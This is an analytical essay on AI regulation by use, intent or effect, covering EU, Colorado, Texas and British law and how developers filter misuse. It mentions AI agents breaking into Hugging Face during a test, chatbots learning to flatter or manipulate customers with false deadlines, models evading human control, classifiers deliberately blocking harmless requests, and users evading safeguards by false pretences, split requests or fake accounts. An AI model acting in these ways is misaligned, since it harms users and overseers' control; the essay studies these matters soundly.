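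American credit law already regulates AI by its use. Diallo (2023), in *The US Must Prioritize Use-Case AI Regulation*, describes how the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that the decades-old Equal Credit Opportunity Act required them to explain a refusal even if an algorithm had made it. A bank that replaces its scoring formula with a chatbot must still give rejected applicants its reasons. Diallo accepts that relying on many separate agencies can leave gaps, particularly when one product falls under several of them.

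Wang and colleagues argue that one law can sensibly cover programs that score job applicants, borrowers and tenants, because they all help someone make a decision about a person and raise similar worries about fairness and explanation. A general-purpose model can also do this, but it can write children's stories, draft legal documents and produce computer code too. These uses raise unrelated concerns, such as unsuitable content, invented court cases and security holes. The applications share no purpose that a rule could target, and what they do share is mostly technical, such as the model's size or training compute. A rule based on those features covers many models but is "shallow", because it ignores the circumstances that make a particular use dangerous.

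Wang and colleagues think testing has the same problem. The vendor of a résumé ranker can hold back some past applications, run the tool on them and compare its predictions with what happened. A general-purpose model has no single correct output to compare with, and its performance on a benchmark may be a poor guide to how it will treat applicants once an employer has written its own instructions and chosen a cut-off. They therefore criticise a California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, for requiring developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm.

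Wang and colleagues' argument is convincing about hiring, because whether a chatbot discriminates depends heavily on how the employer sets it up. It is less convincing about some other dangers. The ability to find security holes in widely used software, for example, depends much more on the model, and a developer can learn a good deal about it by asking the model to find some. Wang and colleagues partly accept this, since they allow technical triggers as a last resort, under strict conditions, for risks such as engineered pandemics.

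Knives are a closer analogy to general-purpose AI than hammers are, because the law regulates them in several ways at once. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) note that airports ban nearly all knives from aircraft cabins, hospitals count surgical tools so that none stay inside patients, and many governments restrict switchblades because of their design. They conclude that no single set of detailed rules could suit a model with countless uses. They also doubt that performance standards or liability would work well, because regulators would struggle to monitor so many uses. They would instead require developers and users to manage risks themselves under supervision, which depends heavily on the supervisor's staff and budget.

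### Colorado keeps the use and changes the duties

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about such things as jobs, housing, credit or health care, regardless of what the maker had written in its documents. A general chatbot could therefore become high-risk when a recruiter relied on it to reject someone. This avoided the European dispute over whose purpose counts, but courts would have had to decide how much a chatbot's summary must influence a recruiter to count as a substantial factor.

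Legislators postponed the act from February to June 2026 and then replaced it in May, before its duties applied. The new law, which takes effect in January 2027, covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences the same kinds of decisions. It drops the impact assessments and the general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. Companies must instead tell people about the technology, explain adverse decisions, and let them correct their data and ask for a human review.

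Colorado thus kept a trigger based on use and mostly changed what the law requires. A woman whom the chain rejects should learn that software influenced the decision and, roughly, why. She might be told that she lacked recent experience, but not that 30% of men and 18% of women got interviews. The 2024 act would have required the chain to look for that gap itself. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but someone has to discover the pattern before suing over it.

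### ChatGPT and the missing category

In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission assumed that each system would have a purpose to compare with the list. ChatGPT appeared while the Council and Parliament were still working on the text. Its purpose depended on what the user typed, and companies that built products on such models could not see how the developers had trained the models.

Legislators responded by regulating the models as well. Every provider must document its model and respect copyright law. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

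France, Germany and Italy opposed this in a joint paper in November 2023. They argued that a two-tier system for these models would break with the Act's technology-neutral approach, because the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They wanted codes of conduct for model developers. Industry groups raised similar objections. France and Germany also had a commercial interest in this position, since each had a prominent startup that built such models, Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany.

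The new rules were less neutral, as the three governments said, but a 2025 study of nine policy documents, most of them from the drafting of the Act, found that they made the law more likely to last. The study assessed the Act's scope, ability to anticipate risks and enforcement, and concluded that the Act would have been badly out of date without the rules on general-purpose models. On this view, a law's durability depends on whether its wording widens or narrows what it can cover as technology changes, and a neutral rule can do either.

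This conclusion is persuasive about scope, but the study came out only a year or so after the Act entered into force, so it could assess the law's potential to last but not its record. The two parts of the addition may also not last equally well. The Act defines a general-purpose model mainly by its "significant generality" and its ability to do a wide range of tasks well, and it mentions large-scale self-supervised training only as an example. This wording resembles "or similar audio visual materials" in the American video act, and a court could apply it to models that engineers build in some new way. The 10^25 threshold for systemic risk is flexible only in that the Commission can change it or designate individual models.

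### Uses that nobody listed

A list of uses can also become outdated without any change in how engineers build models. The original Act banned eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The European Commission's *AI Act* page now lists nine, because legislators added AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ninth ban covers "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. In early 2026, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had caused a scandal by making such images.

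The repair was quick by the standards of the email and crop laws. Legislators acted within months of the scandal, and the ban took effect the same year. Changing the list of bans takes full legislation, so the process would probably have been much slower if the Commission had not already proposed a bill to amend the Act in November 2025.

The Commission must review the list of high-risk uses in Annex III every year and can add to it by itself, but only uses within the eight existing areas. A chatbot sold as a friend or romantic partner fits none of them unless it also, for example, reads emotions from a user's face. The Act requires the company to tell people that they are talking to a machine, and it bans some harmful manipulation. If regulators wanted the full high-risk duties to apply to companion chatbots, they would have to ask the legislature to amend the Act.

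People can notice when a list of uses is outdated. Newspapers can report on a harmful use, victims can complain, and officials can see that the list omits it. Other dangers involve no specific use that a list could include.

### Harm before anyone uses the model

Harm can arise in three ways before any regulated use takes place. Someone may steal a model's *weights* (its parameters), a developer may use a powerful model internally before releasing it, or a model may act against its developer's wishes.

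Use-based rules offer little protection once a model's weights are stolen. The thief will not publish an intended purpose or carry out a conformity assessment, and the developer's promise to exclude high-risk uses does not constrain whoever runs the stolen model. Criminal law can punish the thief afterwards, if the police can find and reach them. A duty to guard the weights has to fall on the developer and apply before the theft. The AI Act has such a duty, but only for general-purpose models with systemic risk.

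Internal use is harder to cover. The Act applies to a general-purpose model when its provider places it on the EU market, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act's preamble adds that a developer's own model should be exempt from the duties for models if the developer uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company that lets an unreleased model write and run code on its own servers may therefore fall outside the rules on models, and writing code is not an Annex III use either.

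Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* treats this gap as reason enough to be wary of treating AI like an ordinary product. Product rules start to apply when a company offers something to customers, so they miss a model that escapes its developer's control before release. Autonomy causes another problem. A customer who misuses a drill is at fault, and the manufacturer is at fault if the drill explodes in normal use. But an agent that serves many people under vague instructions may do something that neither its maker nor any of its users chose. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test in July 2026 were not pursuing any purpose that a provider would have written in a manual.

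Leicht would aim policy at inputs, such as the companies that build advanced models and the compute they use, and accepts that this means tolerating some preventable harm, including more scams and some crimes becoming easier. Rules on uses can do a great deal of good in hiring, so giving them up there would be a serious loss. Leicht's best examples are harms that start with the developer, and they support adding rules for developers more than abandoning rules on uses.

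### Britain's point of use

Britain has no general AI statute. Its government relies on existing regulators, so the financial regulator deals with AI in banking and the medicines regulator with AI in medical devices. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a government minister, describes this as regulating AI "at the point of use", through bodies that already know their sectors. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models.

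In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie urges a Labour government under Andy Burnham to keep that promise while leaving the sector regulators in place. The proposal would require companies to test their most powerful models before release, largely by writing into law the voluntary commitments they made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Ritchie compares this with road safety, where the law sets rules for drivers and also requires manufacturers to fit seat belts.

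Part of the argument for regulating developers is that it could cost less. Suppose a bank, a hospital and a school each buy a chatbot built on the same model, and users can easily trick that model into ignoring its safeguards. Under rules on uses alone, three regulators might each require their own sector to fix a fault that only the developer can properly repair. A rule for the developer would deal with it once. Rules on uses alone could therefore burden the same small companies that Perault wants to protect, since they often build products on other people's models.

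Ritchie also argues that only developers can prevent certain harms, such as models starting sexual conversations with children, helping criminals hack a bank or make a biological weapon, or evading human control. The first example is the weakest, because a company that runs a children's chatbot can filter conversations or choose another model. The other two harms are much harder to prevent at the point of use, especially if the criminal is the user.

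Anthropic's Mythos model is an example of what a government can do without such rules. The model found thousands of unknown security holes in software, and Anthropic chose which organisations got early access so that they could prepare their defences. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies dangerous capabilities, evaluated the model. But the institute can't compel a company to cooperate or fix a problem, and the government had no formal say in who received access.

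One objection is that a regulator with real powers might make companies less willing to share information with the institute. Ritchie would separate the two bodies and strictly limit what the institute may pass on. Another objection is that Britain can't protect itself alone. If a model sold only abroad helped someone start a pandemic, British rules would not keep the virus out, and Britain might lack a model that could help find a cure. Ritchie replies that access to the model may not help much, because attackers may have the advantage in biology. They can try again after a failure, while a vaccine has to work quickly. That weakens the case for having no rules, but it doesn't show that Britain could prevent the pandemic. A British rule on models would do most to prevent harms from products sold in Britain, because a regulator can block those products.

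## How can a court or regulator prove a purpose?

Enforcing a rule based on uses requires evidence of what a product is for, while enforcing a rule based on intent requires evidence of what a person wanted. Judges and regulators usually infer both from visible evidence such as advertisements, prices, designs and emails. They have done this for decades in criminal, medical and copyright law, including in many cases where sellers hid their purposes.

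### Grades of intent

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a guide for US states, gives widely used definitions of four mental states. A person acts with *purpose* if causing the result is their conscious aim, and with *knowledge* if they are practically certain that their conduct will cause it. *Recklessness* means consciously ignoring a substantial and unjustifiable risk. *Negligence* means failing to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

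Suppose a company releases a companion chatbot that sometimes encourages users to hurt themselves. The company acted with purpose only if it wanted this to happen. If its testers warned of the danger and it went ahead without good reason, it was probably reckless. If it never thought about the danger, it was negligent at most.

It is harder to decide whether a company caused harm knowingly. If the testers found the fault in one conversation in 10,000 and the company expects a million conversations a day, about 100 bad ones a day are practically certain. But lawyers hesitate to treat statistical certainty as knowledge, because a builder who puts up enough skyscrapers can also predict that a worker will die. AI companies serve so many people that almost any fault they know about will hurt somebody. A ban on "knowingly" causing harm might therefore cover nearly every product or very little,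 depending on whether judges count statistical certainty as knowledge.

Legislators can also combine different mental-state standards in one offence. According to the Scottish Women's Rights Centre, sharing an intimate image without consent is a crime in Scotland if the person intended to cause fear, alarm or distress or was reckless about causing it. According to Kangs Solicitors, the English offence of creating a fake intimate image of an adult requires the creation to be intentional, but a mistaken belief that the person consented is an excuse only if it was reasonable.

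A product's intended purpose does not depend on anyone's private thoughts. If a vendor sells a "résumé formatter" and secretly hopes recruiters will use it to rank people, the intended purpose is formatting. The intended purpose includes ranking if the vendor's website shows recruiters using the product that way, even if the founder disapproves.

### Drugs, devices and the words on the bottle

In the United States, whether something is a drug or a medical device depends largely on its intended use. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulations define intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for the label. The agency can infer that intent from their claims, the product's design or composition, and the circumstances of sale.

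A court can infer a product's purpose from the seller's claims. In 1969, a federal appeals court held that Sudden Change, a lotion made mostly of water and cow protein, was a drug because its advertisements promised a "face lift without surgery". The same liquid would have been a cosmetic if the seller had claimed only that it made people look better. In a 2001 case, the defendants sold unlabeled balloons of nitrous oxide at a rock concert, and the judge held that the setting could show what the gas was for.

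Knowledge alone is weaker evidence of purpose. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for an unapproved use, and manufacturers usually know when they do. In 2021 the FDA amended its regulations to clarify that this knowledge alone does not make the unapproved use an intended one. The maker of a general chatbot is in much the same position, since it knows that some recruiters use the chatbot to compare applicants.

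Sellers respond by changing their words. In December 2024 the FDA warned several websites that were selling unapproved weight-loss peptides labelled "research use only". The agency discounted the labels because the rest of the sellers' marketing discussed effects on the human body. A more careful seller would have left those passages out. Free speech law also limits the use of this kind of evidence. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out the conviction of Alfred Caronia, a sales representative who had promoted a drug for unapproved uses, because the prosecution had treated the speech itself as the crime.

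Intended use is therefore a good test for products whose sellers have to advertise a use to sell them. It is much weaker for a general-purpose model, because users will find out what the model can do even if its maker doesn't advertise it. An app sold for spotting skin cancer is a medical device, but a chatbot that can assess the same photograph probably isn't one if its maker never mentions the subject.

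### What Grokster wrote in its emails

In 1984 the US Supreme Court held that Sony was not liable for selling video recorders, even though the company knew that some buyers would copy films illegally, because the machines had substantial lawful uses. Twenty years later, Grokster and another company, StreamCast, relied on this decision. They gave away software that let people exchange files directly. The film studios presented a study suggesting that about 90% of the files on one network were copyrighted.

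In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled unanimously against the companies without abandoning the Sony rule. It held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", as shown by clear statements or other active steps. Three kinds of evidence persuaded the justices. Both companies had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service that courts had shut down for infringement, and StreamCast's internal messages were explicit about this. Neither company had tried to develop a filter. Both earned money from advertisements, so they gained from heavy use, and most of the use was infringing.

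The justices added that the lack of a filter could not prove intent without other evidence if the product had substantial lawful uses. They also said the advertising model was not enough by itself. A company that shipped identical software, advertised only lawful uses and never mentioned hoping for infringement in its emails would therefore have had a much better chance of avoiding liability, even though the harm to the studios would have been the same.

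A company's internal communications can help prove its purpose, as they did in 2010 when a federal judge held the file-sharing service LimeWire liable. But an intent test tends to catch companies that were careless about what they wrote. It may also discourage engineers from recording safety concerns, which would do much more harm in AI than in file sharing.

### "Not for human consumption"

Chemists can often change a banned drug slightly so that it no longer matches any substance on the official list. Congress responded with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. It treats a substance as though it were on the most restricted list if its chemical structure is substantially similar to a listed drug's and either its effect is similar or the seller claims or intends that it will be. This rule applies only "to the extent intended for human consumption". Without that condition,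 a laboratory could break the law by stocking a similar chemical for an unrelated experiment.

Sellers tried to avoid the condition by marking packets "not for human consumption". By about 2010, shops across the United States were selling stimulants as "bath salts" and synthetic cannabis as incense under that label. Prosecutors pointed to the price, which was far too high for real bath salts, and to what sellers said about the products. Stephen McFadden supplied such powders to a shop in Virginia, and investigators recorded telephone calls in which he compared their effects to those of cocaine and crystal meth.

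The label did not protect McFadden from conviction, but prosecutors still had to prove what he knew. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that they had to show either that he knew the law controlled the substance or that he knew the features that made it an analogue. An appeals court then upheld some of his convictions and vacated others, because the evidence of his knowledge was strong enough only for some of the sales.

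Congress repaired the consumption test in 2018. Judges may now consider, among other things, the marketing, how well the substance works for its stated use, its price compared with the product it is sold as, and whether the seller knew or should have known that people would swallow, inhale or inject it. A lack of marketing for human use is no longer enough, by itself, to show that the seller did not intend that use. The change took 32 years, and prosecutors must still prove intent case by case. In 2025 Congress permanently put fentanyl-related substances, defined by chemical structure, on the most restricted list of drugs. A buyer's or seller's purpose now matters much less for those substances, though researchers can register to work with them.

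### Texas and the intent to cause harm

Under the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, an unequal outcome cannot by itself prove intent to discriminate. This is close to the reverse of the 2018 drug amendment, under which a harmless label cannot by itself disprove intent. *Texas Joins the Fray and Enacts AI Legislation* (Ackie, Flores and colleagues, 2025) goes slightly too far in saying that the act eliminates disparate impact as a theory of discrimination, because a lawyer could still present a disparity alongside other evidence.

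Some of the act's other bans describe intent differently. Nobody may develop or deploy a system in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. Two other bans cover systems meant to violate constitutional rights and systems for making child abuse images or illegal deepfakes, but they apply only if this was the developer's "sole intent".

The word "sole" makes those bans very narrow. Suppose a developer builds an image generator mainly to sell fake nudes of real people, but also advertises it for swimwear catalogues. The developer's lawyer can argue that the catalogues are a second purpose, even if few customers buy the generator for that use. Old drug labels worked in much the same way, but a Texas developer can admit to the bad purpose and still argue that it wasn't the only one.

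The enforcement provisions also fit an intent rule badly. Companies get 60 days to fix a violation, which makes sense for a paperwork error but also gives somebody who deliberately built a system to discriminate two months to stop. A defendant who discovers a violation by testing its own system has a defence, although tests reveal biased scores much more easily than they reveal motives. The act also presumes that defendants used "reasonable care as required under this chapter", though none of the chapter's prohibitions requires reasonable care. These provisions would suit the broader 2024 bill better and may be left over from it.

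The Texas Legislature's bill analysis, which gives the reasons for passing the act, reports testimony that AI systems "may inadvertently" compromise privacy or perpetuate bias, but the act's discrimination ban does not cover inadvertent bias.

The investigations that Texas's AI act allows are probably more powerful than its bans. *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation* (Ferraro and Saber, 2025) observes that the act bans only a few intentional harms but expands the state's power to investigate. After a complaint through the state's website, the attorney general can demand descriptions of a system's purpose, training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards, along with other documents reasonably necessary for the investigation. Those documents could include emails, where intent usually shows up.

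Driscoll (2026), in *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, found in June that nobody had been sued under the act and the state had collected no penalties. Driscoll points out that the Texas consumer law against deceptive trade practices has a lower threshold of proof. The attorney general had already used that law in a 2024 settlement with Pieces Technologies, a health care AI company, over its claims about accuracy.

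The attorney general, Ken Paxton, used the consumer law again on 23 October 2026, when he sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) quotes allegations that ChatGPT had helped mass shooters and encouraged vulnerable people to die by suicide. These are almost exactly the harms in the AI act's ban on encouraging violence and self-harm, but to use that ban, Paxton would have had to show that OpenAI "intentionally aims" at them, and hardly anybody believes it does. Under the consumer law, the state can argue that OpenAI told people the product was safe when it wasn't.

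That choice is the best evidence so far of how useful the act's intent test is, but it is only one case, and the choice also let Paxton avoid the 60-day wait. Politics may have mattered too. *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) notes that Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was funding Paxton's Senate campaign, and that Texas had taken no action against Musk over sexual deepfakes made with Grok. An intent test gives an enforcer a lot of room to decide whose motives look suspicious, and only the attorney general can bring a case under the Texas act. But this suit shows that an enforcer can be just as selective under a law about deceptive claims.

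### "Objective" or "effect" in the EU

The European Commission's 2021 proposal to ban manipulative AI covered systems that used subliminal techniques "in order to" distort a person's behaviour. The final AI Act also covers purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and it requires either "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. For the ban to apply, the system must impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

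The EU wording still includes an element of intent, because the word "purposefully" applies to manipulative techniques. But under the preamble, nobody needs to have intended the significant harm. In its 2025 guidelines on the banned practices, the Commission recognised that a system can learn manipulative behaviour from its training without anyone planning it. This is an important advantage over the Texas wording, because developers train chatbots partly on users' approval, and a chatbot can learn to flatter or pressure people if that wins their approval.

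A regulator can prove an effect without reading company emails. Suppose a lender's chatbot learns to tell worried customers, falsely, that an offer ends tonight. The regulator compares 10,000 customers who used this chatbot with 10,000 similar customers who used a version without the false deadline, and finds that 6% of the first group and 4% of the second took an expensive loan. The false deadline probably caused about 200 extra loans. The regulator can't tell which 200 customers would otherwise have refused, but it may not need to, because the ban also covers harm to groups.

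The EU rule's requirement of significant harm makes a violation harder to prove, because an unwise loan may or may not be serious enough. The preamble also protects companies when the distortion comes from outside factors they could not reasonably foresee or control. The rule therefore covers more than intended manipulation but does not make companies responsible for every outcome.

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and since that August companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. No regulator appears to have announced a fine under it. The wording may be hard to apply, companies may be complying, or national authorities may still be getting organised, and there is no good way yet to tell these explanations apart.

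### Britain and the reasonable person

Britain has recently created two offences about image generators that treat purpose differently. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime in England and Wales to make or adapt a thing "for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The act became law on 29 April 2026, but the official text still lists this section as prospective, meaning it is not yet in force.

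The offence covers a "thing", which includes a program, a service or "information in electronic form", so the method of making it hardly matters. Someone who fine-tunes an open model on illegal images has adapted a thing. Someone who makes only the small file of parameter changes that others can add to the model, or who distils the altered model into a smaller one, probably has too. Earlier AI law struggled to cover all of these with one rule, but British legislators managed it by naming what the thing is for.

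The section does not explain how a jury should decide what a thing is "for". People who possess or supply a generator have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. People who make or adapt one do not have that defence, presumably because they would almost certainly know their own purpose. The section also provides a defence for work to prevent or investigate crime, which matters to anyone who must handle such tools to stop them.

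Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June, covers tools that make fake intimate images of adults. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant made or supplied the tool for that use. This is closer to the FDA's "objective intent" standard than to a test of the defendant's state of mind. A developer who puts a "remove clothes" button in an app can't avoid liability by testifying that it was meant for medical illustration.

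A developer also has a defence if it proves that it took "all reasonable steps" to prevent people from making such images without consent. This could make the offence work reasonably well for general image models. A prosecutor could point to the model's design and marketing, and the developer would then have to produce its filters, tests and response to complaints. Good filters are a defence under section 99, whereas in *Grokster* the lack of a filter was only supporting evidence of a bad purpose. Section 99 therefore gives a developer a reason to build filters and keep records.

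The weakness is in the first step of the test. If a reasonable person would see a model as a general image tool, the offence does not apply, and the developer does not have to show that it took any steps. A very capable model with no filters and bland marketing might therefore fall outside the offence. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives the police guidance on the offence, but only trials will settle how strongly a missing filter counts as evidence of a tool's purpose.

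### One hiring tool under both tests

The retail chain example shows how much the choice of test matters. In every row below, the chain's biased scoring program gives interviews to 30% of men and 18% of women. The rows differ only in what the managers know and want.

| What happens at the chain | Grade of fault | Intent test, as in Texas | Effect test, as in federal employment law |
|---|---|---|---|
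| Nobody checks the results | Negligence at most | No violation | Liable unless the chain can justify the program |
| An analyst warns that the program may favour men, and managers ignore the warning | Recklessness | Probably no violation | Same |
| An audit reveals the gap, and managers keep the program because it is cheap | Knowledge | Probably no violation, though the audit is evidence | Same |
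| A director keeps the program in order to hire fewer women | Purpose | Violation | Same, and the chain is also liable for intentional discrimination |

A 1979 US Supreme Court case about a Massachusetts law that gave military veterans priority for state jobs helps explain the third row. The Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting "because of" the harm to a group, not merely "in spite of" it. It upheld the law even though more than 98% of the state's veterans were men and legislators obviously knew this. If Texas judges read "intent" the same way, managers could read the audit and lawfully continue as before.

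The effect test also has problems of proof, because it can miss bias at a small employer that it would catch at a large one. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply, and 150 men and 90 women get interviews. If the program treated men and women alike, chance would typically produce a gap of about 2.7 percentage points either way. The actual gap of 12 points is about 4.4 times as large, and US courts usually regard anything above two or three times as strong evidence. At a small shop with 50 applicants of each sex, the same percentages mean 15 men and 9 women get interviews. Chance would then typically produce a gap of about 8.5 points, and the actual gap is only 1.4 times that.

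If the gap is large enough, the chain can still defend the program by showing that it is job-related and a business necessity. That would be difficult here, because the program learned to predict whom the managers would choose, not who would do the job well. Even if the chain succeeded, an applicant could win by showing that the chain refused to adopt a less discriminatory method that would have served it equally well.

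### Careless developers and unforeseeable harm

The main objection to intent tests is that they excuse careless developers and can also reward them, since a company that never measures its impact ratio creates no evidence against itself. Defenders of intent tests reply that effect tests punish people for results they couldn't have foreseen. For example, a supplier might update the chain's chatbot overnight, and the impact ratio might fall from 0.9 to 0.6 before anyone notices.

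This reply is weaker in hiring than it sounds. The chain could not foresee that particular update, but it could easily foresee that updates change a model's behaviour, and it could check the results every week. Bias from old hiring decisions is even easier to foresee, because researchers and journalists have warned about it for years. The reply is much stronger for the developer of a general-purpose model, who might face liability for a combination of uses that nobody had imagined. A foreseeability limit, like the one in the EU's preamble, deals with most of this concern, though it brings back some arguments about what the company should have known.

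A better objection is that employers may respond to an effect test by adjusting results to even out the numbers between groups. In 2003 the city of New Haven gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and no Black candidate scored high enough for an immediate promotion. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that discarding them was intentional discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that the exam was unlawful. An employer that adjusts women's scores after seeing the results would run a similar risk. Employers that use software have a safer option than New Haven had. Before anybody applies, they can compare several versions on old applications and choose the fairest accurate one.

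Federal employment law also ties the remedy to the degree of fault. If a practice has an unjustified disparate impact, a court can order the employer to stop it and give back pay to the people harmed. Only intentional discrimination can lead to compensatory and punitive damages, which Congress added in 1991. This removes much of the unfairness in the overnight-update example, because the chain would mostly have to fix the program and repay what applicants had lost.

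By the same reasoning, the 60-day grace period that Texas gives companies it accuses of deliberate wrongdoing would make much more sense under an effect test, where a company that didn't know its program was biased could use the time to fix it. A company that got the warning and changed nothing could no longer claim the harm was unforeseeable.

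## Can an AI developer tell what a user intends?

A court deciding what someone intended can examine their emails, prices and advertisements. An AI developer usually has only a typed message and has to decide before the model replies. Laws on misuse increasingly leave this judgment to developers. For an image generator with millions of users, for example, the "all reasonable steps" in Britain's offence on fake intimate images will mostly be automatic filters.

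### One question from three people

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how a piece of malware keeps running after the computer restarts. A defender needs the answer to remove the malware, a student to pass an exam, and an attacker to build something similar. All three could type the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could lead to a patch or to a break-in.

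Biology has the same problem. Anthropic, in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic parts of snake venom. Someone planning harm can therefore present the work as ordinary research.

People can also split a harmful project into parts that look harmless. A fraudster might ask for a translation in one conversation and a sorted list of addresses in another, and a filter that checks one request at a time would find no sign of fraud in either.

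AI developers have reported cases in which users obtained help under false pretences. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had misrepresented itself to Claude and used it to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. Three months earlier it had described an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. OpenAI said in October 2025 that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its rules. These counts include only the cases the companies noticed, so a rising number could mean more misuse or better detection.

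### A good filter and a million requests

When misuse is rare, even an accurate filter raises mostly false alarms. Suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a filter catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It flags 95 malicious requests and 9,999 innocent ones, so only 0.94% of the requests it flags are malicious.

Developers don't publish the real share of malicious requests, and how often flags are right depends heavily on it. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety filter, therefore calculates how often flags would be right if 1%, 5% or 10% of texts were harmful. In this example, if 1% of the million requests were malicious, 49% of the flags would be right. With only 100 malicious requests, the developer would have to cut wrongful flags about a hundredfold to reach the same 49%.

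Vetting users can reduce false alarms by exempting people whose legitimate work looks suspicious. Suppose 8,000 of the false alarms come from security professionals, and the developer checks who they are and stops filtering their requests. That leaves 1,999 false alarms. But suppose 20 of the malicious requests come from people who passed the check, perhaps including a dishonest employee of a real security firm. The filter catches 76 of the other 80, so 3.7% of its flags are right, about four times the earlier share. However, 24 malicious requests now get through, up from 5.

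Combining the evidence from all of an account's requests can work much better. Suppose the million requests come from 50,000 accounts that send 20 each, and five of those accounts send all the malicious ones. If the filter's errors are random and the developer acts only on accounts with at least four flags, it will almost certainly catch all five, but it will also act on about two innocent accounts.

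The errors will probably cluster among certain users, though. A filter that mistakes an analyst's first question about malware for an attack is likely to misread the next one too. If nearly all the false alarms come from 500 analysts, and the filter flags almost everything they send, the developer will act against 500 innocent accounts to catch the five malicious ones.

| What the developer does | Right | Wrong | Share right |
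|---|---|---|---|
| Flags single requests | 95 requests | 9,999 requests | 0.9% |
| Exempts vetted professionals | 76 requests | 1,999 requests | 3.7% |
| Acts on accounts with four or more flags, random errors | 5 accounts | About 2 accounts | About 70% |
| Acts on accounts with four or more flags, errors concentrated on 500 analysts | 5 accounts | 500 accounts | 1% |

Attackers can also spread their requests across many accounts. If 100 accounts each send one malicious request, none of them reaches four flags. This already happens with distillation. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that people trying to copy the abilities of the company's models often use thousands of fake accounts.

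How much the false alarms matter depends on what the developer does next. If a flag only sends the request to a weaker model, about 10,000 users get a slightly worse answer, which may be acceptable in exchange for stopping 95 attacks. If the developer closed accounts or called the police on the same evidence, more than 99% of the people affected would be innocent.

### What developers block

OpenAI used to train its models to judge from the user's words whether to answer or refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes why the company changed this. OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question about setting off fireworks but refused a slightly more suspicious version that asked for the same information.

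OpenAI's newer method, used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. During training, one grader scores how helpful an answer is from 0 to 1, a second scores how safe it is, and the model's reward is the two scores multiplied together. A complete answer that scores 1 for helpfulness but seriously breaks the safety policy gets 0, while a general answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets 0.6. For questions about wrongdoing, the policy's test is whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action.

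Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT use. In a controlled comparison with the old method, it made answers to ambiguous requests safer and did about as well on plainly malicious ones. In legal terms, the change is a move from an intent-based rule towards an effect-based one, though the grader can only predict the effect. Intent still matters if the user reveals it, because the model should refuse anyone who announces a plan to hurt people, even if the information they request is harmless.

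Anthropic's most capable models rely more on separate filters. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable is on general sale with strict safeguards, while Mythos has some safeguards relaxed and is available only to vetted users. Fable's filters are classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content and for signs of distillation. When a classifier flags something, a less capable Claude model answers instead. At the launch in June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that this happened in under 5% of sessions on average, although most biology and chemistry requests went to the weaker model.

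Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups:

- **Prohibited:** work such as writing malware or ransomware, which the classifiers should always block, even though defenders regularly use some of the techniques in this group.
- **High-risk dual use:** work such as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) and writing exploits, which they also block.
- **Low-risk dual use:** work such as scanning public systems, which they often allow but also block a large fraction of the time.
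- **Benign:** work such as analysing logs and installing security updates, which they should allow.

Anthropic says legitimate and harmful work in the high-risk group differ in who is doing the work and with what authorisation. The classifier can't check either, so it blocks the whole group. Anthropic also blocked Fable 5 from finding security holes that other widely available models could not find. This limit changes whenever a competitor releases a better model, even if the user's intent stays the same.

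Anthropic knows that its classifiers block some innocent users. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, because a wider margin lets fewer harmful requests through. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

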